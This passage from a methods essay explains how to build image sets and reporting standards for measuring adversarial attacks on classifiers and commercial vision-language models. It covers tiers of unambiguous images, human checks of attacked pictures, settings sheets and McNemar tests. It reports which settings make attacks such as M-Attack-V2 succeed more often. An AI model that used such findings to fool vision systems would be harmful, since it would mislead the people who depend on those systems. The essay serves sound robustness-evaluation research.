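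*Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* shows what would happen if a builder chose photographs that resist attack. Under a PGD attack with a budget of about 2.5, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG16 all scored below 1% on ordinary ImageNet images. On the resistant images, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 scored almost 100%, but both were used to select those images. VGG16, which was not used in the selection, scored 54%. At a budget of about 10, all three scored between 11% and 23% on the resistant images. The resistance therefore depended partly on the models used for the selection, and most of it disappeared when the attacker could make larger changes.

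A tier built this way would make every attack look weak on the models used to choose the images, and it would not measure whether people find the images clear.

### The bird-or-bicycle set

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with the most explicit rules for unambiguous images. Models in the contest had to decide whether a photograph showed a bird or a bicycle. The team chose this pair because people can tell the two apart in almost any image, existing classifiers could do so perfectly on ordinary photographs, and a simple hand-written program could not.

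The photographs came from OpenImages. At least three checkers, called "taskers", judged whether each one contained a bird anywhere and whether it contained a bicycle. Toys, paintings and other depictions counted as a yes. Taskers could answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or an unsure version of either. To choose a "definitely" answer, a tasker also had to be confident that no other tasker would guess the opposite. A bird expert who recognised a blurred shape but expected others to hesitate would have to answer "not sure".

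If one of the two objects was definitely absent and the other might be present, the taskers marked the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and answered three more questions about it. An image entered the set only if it passed every rule:

| Rule | Example of an image it excludes |
|---|---|
| All taskers answer "definitely yes" to one class | A dark shape in a tree that is probably a crow |
| All answer "definitely no" to the other class | A sparrow on a bicycle's handlebars, or a cyclist with a bird printed on her shirt |
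| The subject takes up at least half the image | A gull far out over the sea |
| The subject does not run past the edge | A close-up of a front wheel |
| Nothing hides any part of the subject | A bicycle behind a parked car |
| The subject is real | A plastic flamingo |

The "definitely no" rule is the most useful for an attack study. It ensures that a picture of a bird has no bicycle anywhere, even in the background, so a model that answers "bicycle" is wrong. Having only two classes also helps, because a model cannot make a small mistake such as confusing two breeds of dog.

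The size rule needs a clearer definition. A bicycle is largely gaps, so if a tasker traced only the metal and rubber, a whole bicycle would hardly ever cover half of a photograph. The taskers presumably included the spaces between the spokes and inside the frame, but the published instructions do not specify this.

### Judging attacks in the contest

Attackers in the full contest could submit any image, not just a slightly altered photograph. Submissions would then have no clean original with a known label, so people had to judge each one by the same rules. An attack succeeded only if all the judges agreed that the image was unambiguously a bird, for example, and the model confidently classified it as a bicycle. One such error was enough to defeat a model. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days, and the other half to attackers.

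Models could also abstain, so a model could avoid every error by always abstaining. To prevent that strategy, the organisers required 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images. The detailed rules are stricter and require perfect accuracy on 80% of the set. With 1,000 clean photographs, a model could abstain on 200 but had to get the other 800 right.

Defenders who thought an accepted image was ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which would ask more taskers or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal only in exceptional cases, since they could easily upload a similar image and try again. Each team could submit up to ten attacks a day.

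The right of appeal is more important than it looks because teams can make repeated attempts. If each of three taskers has a 40% chance of calling a doubtful image definite, and all judgements are independent, the image has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of passing all three. A team that uploads ten slight variations has a 48% chance of getting at least one through. A standard set has the same weakness if its builder keeps sending a rejected photograph to new checkers until one group accepts it.

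The organisers also planned to publish every tasker's answers under an anonymous number, and to explain publicly any case in which the board overruled the taskers. Before paying the defender's prize, the board would recheck every attack the taskers had rejected, because one overcautious tasker could otherwise have rejected a valid attack and made its author lose the contest.

### What became of the contest

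Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* opened a warm-up in September 2018. It used three fixed attacks: small pixel changes found by a method called SPSA, small changes found by the Boundary attack, and simple shifts and rotations. The contest's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists these accuracies for models that could skip 20% of the images:

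| Model | Clean | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet trained on ImageNet (September 2018) | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended ResNet trained on birds and bicycles (October 2018) | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two undefended models almost never confused birds with bicycles in clean images, but small pixel changes made them wrong nearly every time. Ambiguity cannot explain such results, which are some of the clearest evidence that an attack can make a model fail on pictures that nobody finds difficult.

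The perfect score in the last row is less conclusive, because the warm-up attacks were fixed and known in advance. Brown and colleagues had blocked both small-change attacks just by adding random noise to the input and rounding the model's output to 0 or 1, which made the model no better at recognising birds. The December 2019 entry was a serious defence, but only the full contest, with attackers free to adapt, could have tested it properly.

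That contest seems never to have started. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the contest. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. Another group took up the idea on a larger scale with the *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021).

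### Obvious mistakes on unaltered photographs

Two classes are too few for most attack studies. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, looked for clear-cut cases among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, though they studied ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier, ViT-3B, had made on 20,000 validation images. They found that 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or labelling errors.

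The reviewers rated about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes as "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. For example, they rated calling a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle as major, but calling a kuvasz, a large white dog, a Great Pyrenees as minor. The team then collected the 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes, and named the set ImageNet-M.

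ViT-3B scored zero on these images because the team had chosen them from its mistakes. CoCa-FT, which was not used to select the images, did best, classifying 42 of the 68 correctly. A photograph that is clear to people can therefore be hard for a strong model even without an attack.

ImageNet-M is a poor source of images for attack tests because its images were chosen based on models' failures. Its ratings of mistakes are more useful. Each rating applies to a particular answer for a particular image, so for a photograph of a kuvasz, "Great Pyrenees" would be a minor mistake and "sundial" a major one. An attack study could rate its successes the same way, so readers could see how many made the model confuse similar things.

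More accurate models may make fewer severe errors. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used a program to sort the errors of more than 900 models, and found that the share of severe errors fell as accuracy rose. Vasudevan and colleagues had found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major errors first, but they compared far fewer models.

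Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) had the same idea for testing language models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, they define a "platinum" benchmark as one cleaned so carefully that a perfect score is possible. They gave questions from 15 existing benchmarks to several models, inspected each question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the reference answer or dropped the question if they found a fault. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, about three quarters of the models' errors had come from faulty questions or reference answers.

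Vendrow and colleagues dropped 352 of the 600 questions in the only benchmark with pictures, more than from any other benchmark. One of these asked whether a baby had socks on, which could not be determined from the photograph. Their method misses any faulty question where the models' answers match the benchmark's, and the ImageNet audits that relied on a classifier to flag suspicious labels have the same limitation.

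### An admission checklist for many classes

The bird-or-bicycle rules need some changes to suit a set with, say, 50 everyday labels. Asking each checker for a "definitely no" to the other 49 would take far too long. Checkers need to be asked only about the assigned target and the few labels that people might confuse with the right one, provided they also list the other objects they see. The rule that the subject must fill half the image also has to be dropped, because busy photographs could rarely meet it.

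An image enters the unambiguous tier if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Ten people choose the same main object, and ten others who see it outlined give it the same name, after merging synonyms.
2. Three checkers answer "definitely yes" to the truth label, and are confident that nobody else would say no.
3. The same three answer "definitely no" to the assigned target and to any label that is easy to confuse with the right one. Toys and pictures of the target count as the target.
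4. The photograph contains at most one other category of object.
5. The subject's outline, including any gaps inside it, fills 10% to 40% of the frame.
6. The whole subject is in the frame and nothing covers any of it.
7. The subject is a real object seen directly, not a toy, a drawing or a reflection.
8. People can recognise the subject without reading any words in the picture.

The last condition comes from the ReImageNet annotations, in which Volkov and colleagues tagged images whose subject can be identified only from visible text. GPT-5.4 was right on 87.3% of single-label images with this tag, compared with 77.9% of single-label images overall. EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained without language, did worse on the tagged images, with 82.0% right compared with 88.8% overall. An attack on such an image might spoil the lettering and leave the object recognisable, which is a different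 kind of success. ReImageNet also tags drawings, toys and reflections, so a builder who starts from ImageNet can remove many unsuitable images before paying checkers.

None of the conditions refers to a model, because eligibility is a matter for scoring.

Two invented photographs show the checklist in use:

| Condition | Plane on a runway | Horse behind a fence |
|---|---|---|
| Main object chosen | plane 10 | horse 10 |
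| Names for the outlined subject | plane 6, aeroplane 4 | horse 10 |
| "Definitely yes" to the label | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| "Definitely no" to the target | toaster, 3 of 3 | dog, 2 of 3 |
| Other categories | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the frame | 22% | 18% |
| Whole and uncovered | Yes | No, a rail crosses the legs |
| Real and seen directly | Yes | Yes |
| Recognisable without text | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Accepted | Rejected |

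Everyone agrees that the second photograph shows a horse, so it would have passed a check on the label alone. One checker was unsure whether a dark patch by the trough was a dog. The builder could avoid that problem by assigning another target, but could not remove the rail. The image is too plain for the cluttered tier, so it goes into the reserve.

Rules this strict also reject some clear images. If each of the twenty people in the first condition has a 2% chance of a slip, such as a typing mistake or a careless click, all twenty will agree on only 67% of clear photographs. A builder who needs 264 images for the tier should start with about 395 clear ones. Removing people who fail control questions reduces this loss without letting in doubtful images.

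### Two success rates side by side

A single overall success rate can hide where an attack succeeds. These invented results are for two attacks on the same model, with 250 eligible images in each tier:

| Tier | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 20% | 50% |
| Cluttered | 55% | 52% |
| Ambiguous | 75% | 56% |
| Ambiguous and cluttered | 90% | 62% |
| **Overall** | **60%** | **55%** |

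A paper that reported only the last row could truthfully say that A beats B by five points, but it would leave out that A's lead comes from photographs on which people hesitate too. A succeeds on 60% of images overall but only 20% of the unambiguous ones, and B is the better attack for showing that a model can fail to recognize an obvious subject.

The overall rate also depends on the share of images from each tier. If 70% of the images were unambiguous and each of the other tiers supplied 10%, A would score 36% overall and B 52%, although neither attack had changed. The rate for a single tier does not depend on this mix, which makes it easier to compare between studies.

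### Objections

Unambiguous photographs differ from many of the images models process in use. Cameras record half-hidden objects in poor light, and *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* argues that hard-to-recognise images are common and important in practice. The top tier is meant to establish whether an attack can cause a plain error, not how often attacks would succeed in a warehouse or on a road. The lower tiers come closer to measuring that, but a company that needs a real estimate should run the attacks on its own pictures. An attacker can also choose an unclear photograph, so a model that resists every attack on the clear ones may still be unsafe.

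Another difficulty is that unanimity removes subjects that only specialists can name. In a comparison by Vasudevan and colleagues, the best human labeller from an earlier ImageNet study scored 99.0% on objects but 95.4% on animals and other organisms, where a model called Greedy Soups reached 98.4%. Broad labels such as "dog" keep many of these photographs in the set, but then an attack that makes a model confuse two species of mushroom counts as failed, even when the confusion would be dangerous. A panel of experts could build a separate unambiguous tier for such a subject if they agree often enough to fill it.

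Unanimity also depends on who the checkers are. All seven of ReImageNet's annotators had a European background, and Volkov and colleagues note that classes such as "abaya", a loose robe worn mainly in parts of the Muslim world, were unfamiliar to them. Ten people from one country may all confidently choose a word that people elsewhere would not use, or one that is wrong. Recruiting checkers from several countries makes this less likely, and a builder should at least record where they came from.

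The tier may also stop separating attacks once they become strong enough. With full access to a model, attacks already succeed on nearly every image, clear or not. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* ran into this problem with 18 classifiers, so it compared the size of the change each attack needed instead of its success rate. Smaller changes tended to be enough to fool the more accurate models, even on the 327 images that all 18 classified correctly. Attack researchers can do something similar by testing several budgets. Two attacks that both score 99% at a budget of 16 might score 70% and 45% at a budget of 4.

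Weak attacks create the reverse problem, and a smaller budget does not help. Several transfer attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded on at most 2% of image pairs, as scored by the judge model. In a tier of 250 images, attacks with true success rates of 1% and 2% would produce about three and five successes, too few to rank them. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take more than two thousand eligible photographs, all of which would have to pass the checklist.

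## Checking attacked images with people

An attack can alter a photograph enough that its original label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) show a photograph of a horse that people no longer call a horse after a standard attack. A weaker attack had already made it look like something between a horse and a dog. A model that answers "dog" for a picture like that may be right. People therefore need to look at the attacked images as well as the clean ones, as the judges in the bird-or-bicycle contest proposed by Brown and colleagues would have done.

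### Valid success

An attack's success is valid if the model gives a wrong answer and people still give the original label. Adding this requirement to the conditional rule gives

valid success rate = Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and h(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ ] / Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

where h(x′ᵢ) is the label that people give the attacked image. Suppose an attack changes the model's answer on 600 of 1,000 eligible images, and people then look at all 1,000:

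| | People still see the original subject | People no longer see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer changes | 540 (valid successes) | 60 (the new answer may be right) |
| Model's answer stays the same | 390 (failed attacks) | 10 (the old answer may now be wrong) |

The valid success rate is 54%, not 60%. One of the 60 images doesn't count as a success if people see the same thing as the model, because the model is then right, or if they see nothing clear, because there is then no correct answer.

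A study could instead drop every image whose subject people no longer see, which gives 540 out of 930, or 58%. That rule overrates destructive attacks. An attack that ruined 900 of the 1,000 photographs and fooled the model on 90 of the other 100 would score 90%, compared with 9% by the formula above.

### How well people do on attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at a budget of 8. The classifier labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images, then the clean versions.

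The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images they checked, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the clean ones. If they had got all the remaining 7,371 attacked images right, their accuracy on the full attacked set would have been 90.46%.

Human accuracy is therefore a better target for robust models than 100%. To score 100%, a model would have to keep answering "horse" for pictures that people no longer recognise as horses. The classifier is 26 points short of a perfect score but about 17 points behind people. A model that scored well above 90% might be giving original labels that no longer fit the attacked images.

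Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, so more than a quarter of the classifier's apparent errors may not be errors. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

The 90.46% figure is rough. People also mislabelled about 11% of the clean versions, so the attack probably accounts for about 7 of the nearly 10 points they lost. The three viewers were colleagues who knew they were looking at attacked images. The validity rule was also lenient, because an image counted as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence or if any two of four judges, the fourth being GPT-4, were right. In a standard set, only people should decide whether an image is valid.

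### When the subject changes and the model's answer does not

The 10 images in the last cell of the table count as failed attacks, although the model may now be wrong about them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* studies this kind of error using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image, a program found a similar image of a different digit and changed the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

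Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a digit's label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one. With alterations limited to 0.4 of the full brightness range, the program changed the labels of 37% of the digits. One of the researchers, editing digits by hand within the same limit, changed the labels of 88%. Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness can't explain the changed labels.

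The researchers then tested a classifier whose developers had proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, its answer was correct and no change within the budget could alter it. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 altered digits but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-edited digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier keeps the original label, even when the changes have turned a 3 into a 5.

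That budget equals 102 on the 0–255 scale, over six times the usual 16, and digits are much simpler than photographs. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary attacks change a photograph's subject. However, the paper cites earlier work in which a pattern with a budget of 16 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect.

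### When small changes sway people

How much an attack affects people depends heavily on the model used to compute it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered animal photographs using either an ordinary classifier or robust ones trained on attacked images. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories.

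Changes computed on the ordinary classifier hardly affected people's answers. With changes computed on one of the robust classifiers at an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

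Changing every colour value by 16 in a picture of that size gives an L2 norm of about 24, so these changes are not much larger than common attacks allow. However, an L2 limit, unlike a limit on each pixel value, lets the attacker concentrate the change on the subject. Attacks computed on robust models, such as the CIFAR-10 attack, need the closest checking.

Attacks computed on ordinary models can also influence people, though much less. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 65 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes on images attacked with a budget of 32 than on images with the same pattern added upside down. The upside-down pattern is a good control because it adds just as much noise but hardly affects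 models.

Elsayed and colleagues assumed that the attack had not changed the true class, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original subject. Their evidence was mostly the example images, plus an email survey of 13 people about one picture. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the cat-and-dog test with no time limit. Fifty people made mistakes on 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls. So at a budget of 32, most attacked images keep their original subject, but some may not.

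Veerabadran and colleagues also tested budgets from 2 to 16. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a named object, such as a cat. In one experiment the photograph showed neither of the attacks' two target objects, so people might have to choose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Even at a budget of 2, people chose the version altered towards the named object 52% of the time, reliably more than half. A neural network that had not been used to make the changes chose that version 85% of the time.

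Two attacked photographs of omelettes can both still look like omelettes even if people slightly favor one as more cat-like. When people had to classify single attacked images, they made few mistakes even at a perturbation budget of 16. Attacks made through ordinary models at the usual budgets therefore probably seldom make a photograph's subject unrecognizable, so checking a sample should be enough.

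### How the answer options affect the result

In Zhou and Firestone (2019), *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people tried to guess what a classifier had called 48 patterns that looked like nonsense. When choosing between the classifier's label and a random one, they chose the classifier's 74% of the time. With all 48 labels to choose from, about 90% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than expected by chance.

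Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) reanalysed the results and found much weaker agreement. A participant needed only two matches out of 48 to count as better than chance, and by their calculation 45% of people guessing without seeing the images would have passed. The average participant matched the classifier on about 10% of the patterns, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half.

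They then ran new experiments. In one, people chose among four labels for each of ten of the patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted some visible feature of the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For a pattern with a glowing orange curve, the options were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement also depended on which patterns the researchers chose.

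When people label images by choosing from a list, easy wrong options can hide the fact that an attacked image no longer looks like its original subject, just as they can hide a model's error. If an attacked horse now looks mostly like a dog, nearly everyone offered "horse", "ship", "truck" and "kettle" will still choose "horse", but many people who can type any word will write "dog".

The wording of the question also matters. Zhou and Firestone used photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, such as a daisy that a classifier called a jaguar. People asked to guess the classifier's label chose it over a random label about 73% of the time. They could do this while still seeing a daisy, so their guesses don't show that the subject had changed.

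### A procedure for the check

1. **Ask the same question as for the clean images.** Viewers name the main object freely before they answer any yes/no question about a target.
2. **Use viewers who have not seen the original.** Someone who has seen the clean horse will find it more easily in the altered picture. Each viewer should see only one version of any photograph.
3. **Mix in clean images**, about half of the total. They show how often people miss the truth label without any attack, and they stop viewers from assuming that every picture is a trick.
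4. **Set no time limit.** Brief displays cause mistakes that people would not make otherwise, so they make attacks look more destructive than they are.
5. **Check the same share of eligible images for every attack and tier**, drawn at random. The sample should include images on which the attack failed, because the model may be wrong about some of those as well.

With 250 eligible images in each of four tiers, checking a fifth of them means checking 200 attacked images per attack. Suppose the attack changed the model's answer on 120 of these, and people no longer see the subject in 12 of the 120. Then 90% of the successes are valid, and an overall success rate of 60% becomes a valid rate of 54%. Because people checked only a sample, the valid rate has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

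Showing each image to five viewers is practical. Two attacks would need 400 attacked images and 400 clean ones, so viewers would give 4,000 answers, which would take about 11 hours at ten seconds each. In the unambiguous and cluttered tiers, a builder could count the subject as still visible if at least four of the five viewers name it. If each viewer makes a mistake 2% of the time, this rule would wrongly reject only about 0.4% of clear images.

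That rule does not work in the ambiguous tiers, where people disagree about the clean images too. There the builder should compare how often people give the truth label before and after the attack. If they write "otter" for 60% of the clean otter photographs and 57% of the attacked ones, the attack has hardly affected what people see.

### Recognising the subject and noticing the change

Some studies ask people whether an image has been altered, rather than what it shows. For their attack on commercial vision-language models, Zhao and colleagues asked people to label each of 25 attacked and 25 clean images "perturbed" or "clean". The participants caught 42% of the attacked images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

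Zhao and colleagues stress that 58% of the attacked images passed as clean at the larger budget. But people mistook only 2% of the clean images for perturbed ones, so they could clearly see something in many of the attacked ones. The 27.4% is far below the detection rate of over 80% that *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* found at the same budget, so the attack and the test must also affect how noticeable a change is.

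In a second test, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick those 20, although all 40 were perturbed. People picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack and about 30% of those from each of the two versions of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick half of the images, the four percentages must average 50%. The percentages therefore show which attacks are more visible than others, but not how often people would notice each attack.

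If people still recognise the subject of an attacked image, a study can claim that the model is wrong about a picture people read correctly. It can claim that an attacker could get the image past a person if people cannot notice the change. An image can pass one of these checks and fail the other. A grainy picture of a horse is obviously altered, but the model is still wrong to call it a toaster. If an attack changes the horse into a convincing dog, the image may look like an ordinary photograph, but the model is right to answer "dog".

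Zhao and colleagues did not ask people what the attacked images showed. Doing so would be useful, because they observe that the changes made by their successful attacks tend to contain clearer shapes related to the target. If the target is a cake and people can also see a faint cake in the image, model output that mentions cake partly describes what is there.

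## Comparing attacks and keeping the set usable

Two teams can use the same image files, labels and attack but report different success rates because they prepared the images, ran the attack or interpreted the model's outputs differently. A standard set therefore needs a sheet specifying these settings as well as the photographs.

### Settings that change the result

**Resizing and cropping.** Most classifiers come with a standard preparation step. For ResNet-50, it resizes the picture to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. Many transfer studies skipped this step for attacked images. Li and colleagues, who built the 2023 benchmark TA-Bench, measured the effect using the repeated-step panda method at a budget of 8. Adding the step raised the models' average accuracy on attacked images from 86.16% to 87.79%. The models had classified every clean image correctly, so the attack's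 success rate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%.

Heavier resizing can affect some attacks more than others. *CAAD 2018* (2018) enlarged attacked images from 299 pixels to 399, shrank them to 199 and restored them to 299. Against classifiers that the attacker had not used, the success rates of gradient-based attacks fell only slightly. The success rate of the paper's own method, a network trained to produce the altered image, fell much more but was still higher than theirs.

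**File format and rounding.** *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* warns that rounding pixels to whole numbers can restore the right answer, even on the classifier used to compute the attack. The risk is greatest for attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. JPEG compression alters pixels further. In an example from *From Attack to Defense* (2024), a ResNet-152 classifier labelled an attacked image of an airship as a sea cucumber, and JPEG filtering restored the right label with almost 100% confidence.

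JPEG compression can weaken newer attacks much more on one model than on another. Zhao and colleagues saved images from their attack, M-Attack-V2, as JPEGs at quality 75. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. PNG is the safer format for a comparison because it stores whole-number pixel values exactly.

**Image size.** *From Attack to Defense* found smaller images generally more vulnerable to two attacks that query the model repeatedly. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack became less effective as resolution rose. The linear argument behind the panda method predicts the opposite, since a larger image has more pixel values to change. A result at 224 pixels may not hold at 640.

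Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. In *CAAD 2018*, the trained network did poorly at budgets of 2, 4 and 6, but overtook the momentum attack MI-FGSM above 8. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2's success rate rose from 13% of image pairs at a budget of 4 to 44% at 8 and 68% at 16.

The number of steps is a poor measure of effort because the amount of computation per step can vary widely. Zhao and colleagues gave M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 300 steps each, but M-Attack uses one crop of the image per step, while M-Attack-V2 uses ten, along with two extra target pictures. By the paper's formula for computation, a step of M-Attack-V2 takes about 17 times as much. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500, but it had used 1,000 crops to M-Attack's 500. Zhao and colleagues also report that M-Attack-V2 takes only 9% longer to run, but they measured this with two crops per step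 instead of ten.

In the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues instead limited running time to 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images. The top three untargeted attacks typically used between 421 and 497 seconds. The fourth-placed attack used 76 seconds and scored 76.9%, only 1.3 points below the winner.

An attack's settings also affect how it compares with others. In one test on GPT-6 Luna, M-Attack succeeded on 21% of pairs when each step could change a pixel value by 1, and on 41% when the step size was 0.5. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 75% and 79%, so its lead fell from 54 points to 38. Results on Luna vary a good deal between runs, which may explain part of the difference. A fair comparison gives every attack the same amount of tuning, on images outside the test set.

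The models used to compute an attack can affect the comparison. Zhao and colleagues also compared M-Attack-V2 with MPCAttack on GPT-6 Astra. With each attack computed on its usual models, M-Attack-V2's rate was 60% and MPCAttack's was 48%. When M-Attack-V2 used MPCAttack's models, its rate rose to 74%, which increased its lead from 12 to 26 percentage points.

The name "ResNet-50" does not fully identify the model under attack. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used software library, now supplies newer ResNet weights that resist attacks better. For a commercial model, a study should record the exact version, the date and the reasoning setting. On GPT-5, M-Attack beat FOA-Attack 98% to 94% at low reasoning effort but trailed 93% to 96% at high effort. With 100 pairs, neither gap is large enough to establish a winner.

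Asking for a full description produces more words than asking for one name, which gives more chances to match a keyword. The judge model can also change the result. AttackVLM, which hardly works on any of these commercial models, matched keywords at the loosest threshold on 6–8% of pairs in a test judged by GPT-4o and on 11–18% in later tests judged by GPT-6.1 Sol. The models under attack had changed too, so the judge may explain only part of the rise. *VisInject* shuffles the order in which its judge sees the clean and attacked answers, because judge models tend to favour one position.

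A completed settings sheet for an invented study might look like this:

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Image set | Version 1.2, all four tiers |
| Preparation | Sent at 299 × 299, no cropping |
| File format | PNG, whole-number pixel values |
| Budget | 8 on the 0–255 scale |
| Effort | At most 1,000 gradient calculations per image |
| Attacker's models | Four named models, with checksums of their weights |
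| Model under attack | Exact version, low reasoning effort, 3–5 December 2026 |
| Prompt | "Name the main object in one everyday word." |
| Repeats | Three answers per image |
| Matching | Accepted label set, with a named judge model for unmatched answers |

### Comparing attacks tier by tier

With identical settings, an overall rate can still favour the wrong attack if the two studies used different mixes of images. In this invented case, one team tested attack A mostly on clear photographs and another tested attack B mostly on cluttered ones:

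| | Clear | Cluttered | Mix tested (clear/cluttered) | Overall | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40% | 80% | 80/20 | 48% | 60% |
| Attack B | 30% | 70% | 20/80 | 62% | 50% |

B's overall rate is 14 points higher, yet B does worse on both kinds of image. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because most of B's images came from the tier where both attacks do well.

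The remedy is to calculate both overall rates with the same weights:

standardised rate = Σₜ wₜ · rₜ

where rₜ is the success rate in tier t and wₜ is that tier's share of an agreed mix. The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. A would lead by 10 points under any shared weights, because it leads by 10 in each tier.

Standardising makes the rates somewhat less precise, since a tier with few images can have a large weight. If each team used 1,000 eligible images, the margin of error is about 3.3 points for A's standardised rate and 3.6 for B's. The margin for the difference is 4.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain A's lead.

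When each attack leads in a different tier, the weights determine which one ranks higher overall. The builder should therefore fix the weights when releasing the set, and researchers should report the tier results beside the combined figure. The calculation also assumes that both studies graded their images by the same rules, so it cannot correct for one team grading an image "clear" when another would grade it "cluttered".

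### A paired test on the same images

When two attacks use the same images, researchers can compare them photograph by photograph. Suppose attacks C and D both run on 1,000 images that are eligible for one model:

| | D succeeds | D fails |
|---|---|---|
| C succeeds | 420 | 80 |
| C fails | 50 | 450 |

Attack C succeeds on 500 of 1,000 images (50%) and attack D on 470 (47%). If the two rates came from separate samples, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.4 points, so the result would be inconclusive.

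McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the pairing. The 870 images on which both attacks succeed or both fail do not help to separate them. Only the other 130 do, and if the attacks were equally good, those should split roughly 65 to 65. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

(80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 900 / 130 ≈ 6.9

If two attacks were equally good, this number would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 6.9 less than 1% of the time. C's lead is therefore probably real, though it is only 3 points, give or take 2.2.

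The same totals can lead to a different conclusion. Suppose C alone succeeds on 280 images, D alone on 250, and both on 220. C still has 500 successes and D 470, but the statistic is now 900 / 530, or 1.7, which chance could easily produce. A reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell these cases apart, which is the main reason to publish the result for every image.

The formula is an approximation that needs perhaps 25 or more disagreements. With fewer, researchers can calculate the odds directly, as with coin tosses. FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack on GPT-6 Astra, four pairs in 100, would be weak evidence even if those four were the only disagreements, because four fair coins all land the same way up one time in eight. If every disagreement favoured the same attack, it would take six to pass the usual 5% threshold.

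Testing many attacks also raises the risk of finding differences that aren't real. Thirty attacks make 435 pairs, and about 22 of those would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance even if all thirty attacks were equally good. It is better to choose the few comparisons that matter before running any tests.

The published record should include the clean answer, the attacked answer and the attacked image. FOA-Attack released its attacked images, so Zhao and colleagues could test them on later models. SGHA-Attack did not release the generated pictures that guide its attack. Zhao and colleagues had to use the fallback in the official code, and success stayed at 4% or below on all six commercial models. This result does not show whether the attack is weak or the missing pictures were essential to it.

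### What existing benchmarks fix

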